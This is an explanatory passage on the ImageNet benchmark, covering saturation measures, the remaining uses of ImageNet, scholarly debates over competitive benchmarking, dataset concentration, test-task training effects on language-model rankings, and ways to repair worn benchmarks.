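ImageNet therefore has enough pictures to rank the leading models, but it is much less clear that the ranking reflects how well they recognise objects. DINOv3 was 0.7 points behind SigLIP 2 and 0.9 behind the Perception Encoder on the original labels, but all three scored 90.4% or 90.5% on the ReaL labels. A larger test set or a different α would not have revealed this discrepancy.

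The index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues had no independent estimate of the ceiling for most benchmarks, so they used the best score so far, which the top model always matches. ImageNet's relabelled validation set gives a better estimate of about 88% to 91%, depending on whether pictures without a valid class are counted, so the leading models clearly meet the second condition. Whether they meet the first depends on α and on which models are on the list.

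Akhtar and colleagues mention ImageNet as a benchmark where most new models score near the ceiling, but they built their index for language models and left out benchmarks that include images. The formula works for any accuracy on a fixed test set, though their categories reflect the spread they found among text benchmarks. Language-model leaderboards also usually include current models, whereas the top scores on the ImageNet leaderboard date from 2021 to 2023, and few leading laboratories still seem to be trying to beat them.

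### What 60 text benchmarks have in common

Of the study's 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The oldest was 114 months old, whereas ImageNet's 1,000-class set has been in use for more than 170 months.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference alone was not statistically significant, but when Akhtar and colleagues analyzed many properties together, age was still one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation. Citation counts predicted little once age was taken into account. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that years of work on a fixed test gradually push the top scores closer together, although their data cannot establish the cause.

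The other consistent predictor was size: larger test sets were less saturated. This follows partly from the formula, because at α = 0.5 adding items still reduces the standard error, which lowers S for the same gap.

Benchmarks built by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and a few, such as the puzzle test ARC-AGI, remained unsaturated despite long use. ImageNet is old and was crowdsourced. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more often saturated, but they were also older, which makes the comparison difficult.

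Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation, which is plausible, since models can approach a ceiling without anyone seeing the answers. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The result is also weak evidence about whether hiding the answers prevents inflated scores, which was the purpose of ImageNet's hidden test set.

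### Where ImageNet is still useful

Volkov and colleagues note that ImageNet results appear in "virtually every recent vision architecture paper". Many of these papers present models that aren't meant to set a record and that score well below the ceiling, where a gap of one or two points is easier to interpret.

ImageNet still separates models most clearly among small networks, built for phones and other devices with little computing power. *CoCAViT* (2025) introduced a family of small vision transformers and trained them from scratch on ImageNet. The version with 11 million parameters scored 82.7%, while three networks of comparable size scored 81.5%, 78.7% and 77.1%. The smallest of these gaps is 600 images, or about five standard errors by the ordinary formula. The version with 21 million parameters led its closest rival by half a point, and the version with 28 million only tied with a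 larger existing network.

Such comparisons only work if the models were trained similarly. TinyViT, the closest rival at both of the smaller sizes, scored 83.1% in its 21-million-parameter version when trained on ImageNet alone. The archived leaderboard lists a TinyViT of the same size at 86.2%, but that one used larger images and outside data, and was trained to match a bigger model's outputs.

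ImageNet is also useful while a large model is still in development. Mishra and colleagues tested whether to rebalance their Facebook and Instagram pictures so that common subjects appeared less often and rare ones more often. They trained a fairly small network both ways, and rebalancing raised accuracy on ImageNet from 65.4% to 72.7%. They made other choices in the same way, such as how many parts of a picture the network could ignore to save computation. Their final model reaches 89.3%, and its advantage over its main rivals is mostly that it needs less computation, because it processes 288 pieces of each picture while they process 1,024.

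Researchers who train networks without labels use ImageNet to test how much the networks have learned. DINOv3, whose training images included ImageNet's, reached 88.4% accuracy with a simple classifier on top. Its predecessor, DINOv2, reached 87.3%, and two other networks trained without labels reached 85.9% and 84.8%. These gaps are wide enough to be informative, but the 1.1 points between DINOv2 and DINOv3 understate the improvement. DINOv3 is 10 points better on the artworks of ImageNet-R and almost 13 points better on ObjectNet's photographs of household objects.

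Researchers also use ImageNet to train image generators. They generate new pictures of each of the 1,000 classes and compare these with real ones, usually by calculating the Fréchet Inception distance. To do this, they run both groups of pictures through a network trained on ImageNet and measure how much the average and the spread of its outputs differ between the groups. A lower distance is better. The ceiling on classification scores does not apply to this measure because it compares whole collections of pictures rather than scoring individual answers.

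## What ImageNet implies for measuring progress with benchmarks

ImageNet scores overstated accuracy on new pictures, counted some wrong answers as correct, and poorly predicted performance on tissue slides. But for most of a decade, they ranked competing networks in roughly the right order. People who study benchmarks disagree about whether the flaws or the ranking matters more.

### The case for competitive testing

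Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, defends benchmarks while granting most criticisms of them, including that fixed test sets narrow research, competition invites gaming, and scores often fail to carry over to the real world. In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The field advanced even though researchers put test sets on the internet and competed on them for years, against statisticians' advice to keep them locked away.

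Hardt's explanation is that models usually keep their rank when the dataset changes, but not their scores. Popular models rank much the same on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, so developers could test network designs on CIFAR-10's small images and try only the promising ones on ImageNet. Models also kept their order on ImageNetV2, although their accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and Salaudeen and Hardt found the same order on ImageNot. If Hardt is right, benchmarks are useful for choosing between methods, but an accuracy of 76% should not be treated as a measure of a network's general visual ability.

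In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho attributes AI's fast progress to three habits that any field could copy: researchers share data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on common challenges. ImageNet had all four elements of his definition of a challenge, as quoted by 2i2c, a non-profit for research computing: a public dataset, a numerical measure of success, enrolled competitors and a public leaderboard. Benjamin Recht, whose replications include the ImageNetV2 study, wrote a commentary on Donoho's article, which is listed in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024). Recht's replications are among the best evidence that rankings can remain valid after years of public reuse of a benchmark.

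Donoho's claim about causes is hard to test, because fast graphics processors and huge collections of web data arrived in the same years. But benchmark-driven research has also succeeded outside computer vision. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* counts the 2024 Nobel Prize for John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, who predicted protein structures with AI, as the first awarded for such work.

### The museum of everything

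Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) think that researchers treat ImageNet like the museum in the children's book that gave their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, its title. In the book, the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. It has rooms for carrots and for things found on walls, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

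Raji and colleagues question ImageNet's construct validity, which is whether it measures what people claim it measures. ImageNet's makers described it as the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world, and others came to treat a higher score as progress towards general visual ability. But the makers took its classes from WordNet, which had a different purpose, rather than deriving them from a theory of vision. The pictures are also a narrow sample. In the 2011 version, 45% came from the United States and 1% from China, and searches in Hindi would have produced very different pictures of a "wedding" or of "spice". Raji and colleagues do not think a bigger dataset would help, since any collection leaves out most of the world.

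They also distrust averages, citing an example from the researcher Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for sorting irises, but judging whether a mushroom is safe to eat requires 99% or more.

A defender can answer that a ranking does not require a representative dataset, since ImageNot's equally arbitrary classes produced the same ranking. The critics' best reply is that a ranking covers only the methods people tried, and benchmarks influence what people try. Replicating ImageNet cannot show how a neglected method would have done. Raji and colleagues recall that chess drew the AI researchers of the 1960s towards deep tree search, and that other approaches suffered. They think general benchmarks such as ImageNet have similarly encouraged models that need a lot of data and computing power.

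ImageNet's history supports Hardt on comparisons between designs trained on the same web photographs, and researchers mostly used ImageNet for such comparisons until about 2018. The history does not support claims that a system sees better than people do. Raji and colleagues mainly criticize claims of this kind, but they accept that benchmarks are useful for concrete, well-defined tasks.

### Many papers, few datasets

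If one dataset cannot represent vision, it matters how much research depends on it. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this with Papers With Code, a catalogue that volunteers helped to maintain. They looked at 26,691 papers on 133 tasks and calculated a Gini coefficient for each task, the measure that economists use for income inequality. If papers use dataset i a total of xᵢ times, and there are n datasets, then

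G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n × Σⱼ xⱼ)

Koch and colleagues multiplied this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose papers on some task use one dataset 70 times and three others 10 times each. G is then 360/800, or 0.45, and the corrected figure is 0.60, which was the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for task size and age, they estimated that concentration had risen by 0.11 since 2015.

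Researchers also often use datasets made for other tasks. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation tested their models on data made for that task. Twelve institutions introduced the datasets that account for more than half of all recorded uses.

Other studies found similar concentration. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that the most popular 5% of computer vision datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others together. For language models, *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) measured a Gini coefficient of about 0.89 for benchmark influence across 424 institutions, which made it far more unequal than model production.

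Koch and colleagues concede that some concentration is healthy, because a field has to examine a benchmark closely before relying on it, and only a few institutions can afford to build large ones. Defenders of benchmarks could add that fifty papers using fifty different datasets can't be ranked against each other. But concentration also means that each flaw in a benchmark affects more papers. ImageNet's makers filled the "canoe" class with kayaks, and the mistake entered the results of thousands of papers.

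### Why ImageNet's rankings held

Several features of ImageNet made its rankings more reliable than its scores. Most competitors trained on the same 1.28 million images, so a better score usually meant a better method. They competed on one task with one main measure. The test set was large and similar networks made similar mistakes, so luck had less effect on the rankings. People could also still judge, though imperfectly, whether an answer was right.

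The first of these protections weakened on ImageNet once laboratories added private pictures to their training data. Language models have never had this protection. Companies train them on huge amounts of web text and often do not publish which text they used, so outsiders cannot know what a model was trained on.

Language models are also tested on many tasks, and developers combine the results. Hardt compares this to an election, in which the choice of voting rule can decide the winner. If model A beats model B on one test and B beats A on another, their average ranks are equal. Suppose a weak model C then joins, coming last on the first test but placing between B and A on the second. A's average rank is now 2 and B's is 1.5, so B leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular collections of tests can reorder the top models in this way.

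Grading has become harder too. When models are as good as the people who assess them, researchers often use another model as the judge, but these models score their own answers too highly. Researchers can correct for this bias with a small number of human verdicts. If the tested model is at least as good as the judge, however, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human verdicts would.

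### Practising for the exam

Differences in training data can distort a ranking of models in two ways. The first is contamination, which means that test questions have got into the training data. The second is training for the test task, which means adding questions of the same type as those in the test, such as thousands of multiple-choice quizzes. Training for the test task breaks no rule, but it can still put the weaker of two models ahead.

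Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect of such practice on 56 language models. They used MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They chose November 2023 as the dividing line, because developers began to describe this kind of practice in reports on models from about then. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted

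accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computation used in training, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. They then trained every model further on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU or 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and fitted the formula again.

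| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer models' lead after equal practice | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models' gain from practice alone | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |

The last row comes from a separate test on the larger of the older models. It shows that practice alone can produce a lead about as large as the one observed.

Memorised questions probably do not explain the newer models' lead. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the same answers as options to choose from, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. A model that had memorised the content should have done well in both formats.

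The ranking of model families also changed. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, while the Pythia models did no better than chance. After equal practice, models from all three families performed about equally when they had used similar amounts of computation.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the comparison to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Kendall's rank correlation between benchmarks averaged 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after all models received the same fine-tuning for each benchmark. On average, two benchmarks therefore disagreed about the order of about 24% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 12% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

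Some of that agreement is to be expected, because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and a model 200 times larger usually does better on every test. Zhang and colleagues recommend equal practice for choosing a model to train further. Most users want to know how well a model works as it is, and they accept that ordinary testing is still useful for that. Equal practice also requires permission to retrain the model and at least a thousand practice questions, so an outsider could not apply it to a closed model on a test with a few dozen problems.

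### Fourteen months instead of nine years

AlexNet got 57% of ImageNet's validation pictures right in 2012, and the record passed 90% in early 2021. Scores rose faster on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* then reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the tier saturated.

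The scores could reflect leaked problems, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the withheld ones, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. But this check could miss a ten-point advantage on the easier tiers, where only 53 solutions were withheld and the standard error of the gap is about 7.5 points. Astra has also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is better evidence that the progress is real.

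SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, became less useful for reasons closer to ImageNet's. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. ImageNet's labels have a similar fault, since they count a model as wrong when it correctly names a screwdriver beside the labeled hammer. Researchers took eight years to measure that fault in detail.

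Newer benchmarks also have less settled rules. OpenAI gives Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, as 99.9%. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that the 62.7% comes from the benchmark's standard testing software, which treats all companies' models alike. The software around the model therefore changed the score by about 37 points. On ImageNet, testing the frozen AIMv2 model in a different way changed its score by 1.6 points.

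### What to do with a worn benchmark

ImageNet researchers have tried most of the available repairs, so their costs and benefits are fairly well known.

Correcting the labels is slow but has had large benefits. Shankar and colleagues describe their relabeling as a year-long experiment, and ReImageNet's seven annotators were still revising their work in 2026. The corrections showed how much models had learned to fit the original labels, and anyone can easily rescore an old model on the new labels. But relabeling cannot make the test harder, and Peychev and colleagues note that the best models already exceed 95% under corrected labels.

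*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that when annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect only one label per item. With money for 10,000 judgements, it is better to label 10,000 pictures once than 2,000 pictures five times. This is a reason not to spend too much on cleaning labels, but it applies best to random errors. Many of ImageNet's errors follow patterns that networks learn from the training set, and adding pictures with the same errors would only reward those networks more consistently.

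Rebuilding the test set taught researchers a lot about ImageNet but fixed few of its problems. ImageNetV2 drew on over two million judgements of candidate pictures and still had the same kinds of label error. Rebuilding is more useful for language models, because the new test can use material that did not exist when the model was trained. OpenAI worried that Astra might have learned about old software vulnerabilities in training, so it built a new hacking test using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. The drawback, as with ImageNetV2, is that scores on the new test are not comparable with earlier ones.

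Hiding the test takes little effort and protects against tuning, especially with a limit on submissions or an algorithm like the Ladder. But it does not stop models from learning labelling habits from public training data, and the study of 60 text benchmarks found no sign that private tests saturate less. Keeping a test secret is also harder with language models, because many run on their developers' computers, and testing one means sending the questions there. *Position* (2025) therefore argues that researchers should consider a test leaked as soon as anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model. It proposes replacing fixed tests with competitions in which independent teams attempt a task during the same limited period. Later researchers could not repeat the identical test, so the field would lose part of the exact repeatability that Donoho credits for its speed.

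People can also renew a benchmark by repeatedly searching for new items that current models get wrong. Hardt's group proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. A more practical danger, illustrated by ImageNet-Hard, is that searching for model failures also turns up items with wrong labels.

Replacing the task gives the most new information. ObjectNet and BioBench exposed large differences between models that did not show in ImageNet scores, and cleaning ImageNet's labels would not have revealed them. Raji and colleagues favour this approach, with tests for specific uses, and also recommend studying a system's errors and removing its parts one at a time to see what each contributes. However, it is hard to get researchers to switch. Koch and colleagues found that most communities had created more datasets than they had borrowed, but still used the borrowed ones more.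 Koch and colleagues want funding for less wealthy institutions to build good datasets, though money alone would not make others use them.

For comparing image classifiers, correcting ImageNet's labels probably gives the most benefit for the effort, because it keeps the same pictures and training set and still allows comparison with older models. Testing models that read X-rays requires a different benchmark.

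### How to read a one-point gain

When a model gains one point on ImageNet, the cause of the gain is in more doubt than the gain itself. One point is 500 of the 50,000 test pictures, and chance in the choice of pictures cannot explain a difference that large. By Yadav and Bottou's test, a gap of about 380 pictures would be enough to rule out chance even if the two models' results differed on all 50,000.

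If two networks were trained in the same way on ImageNet alone and score around 75% or 80%, a one-point lead probably means that the better one recognises about one more picture in a hundred, and it should keep that lead on similar new photographs. A one-point lead means less near 90%. Among the stronger models that Beyer and colleagues tested, a one-point gain on the original labels corresponded to a gain of only half a point on the ReaL labels, so researchers who claim such a gain should report both scores. If the networks were trained on different pictures, the comparison is weak evidence about their designs, because outside data alone raised one network's score by 2.1 points.

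Readers have to interpret a one-point gain more carefully for language models. On MMLU, one point is 140 questions, which is also more than chance usually explains, but unequal practice once accounted for a difference of seven points. On the original FrontierMath Tier 4, each of the 48 problems was worth 2.1 points, so a gain of exactly one point was impossible. A model that solved every problem another model did would have to solve three more, a gain of about six points, to pass Yadav and Bottou's test.

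Anyone choosing a model for their own pictures can learn more from a small test on those pictures than from ImageNet scores. CLIP and a ResNet-101 were equally accurate on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. On 50 typical ObjectNet photographs, CLIP would classify about 20 more correctly than the ResNet-101, and a lead of 13 would be enough to show that it was better.
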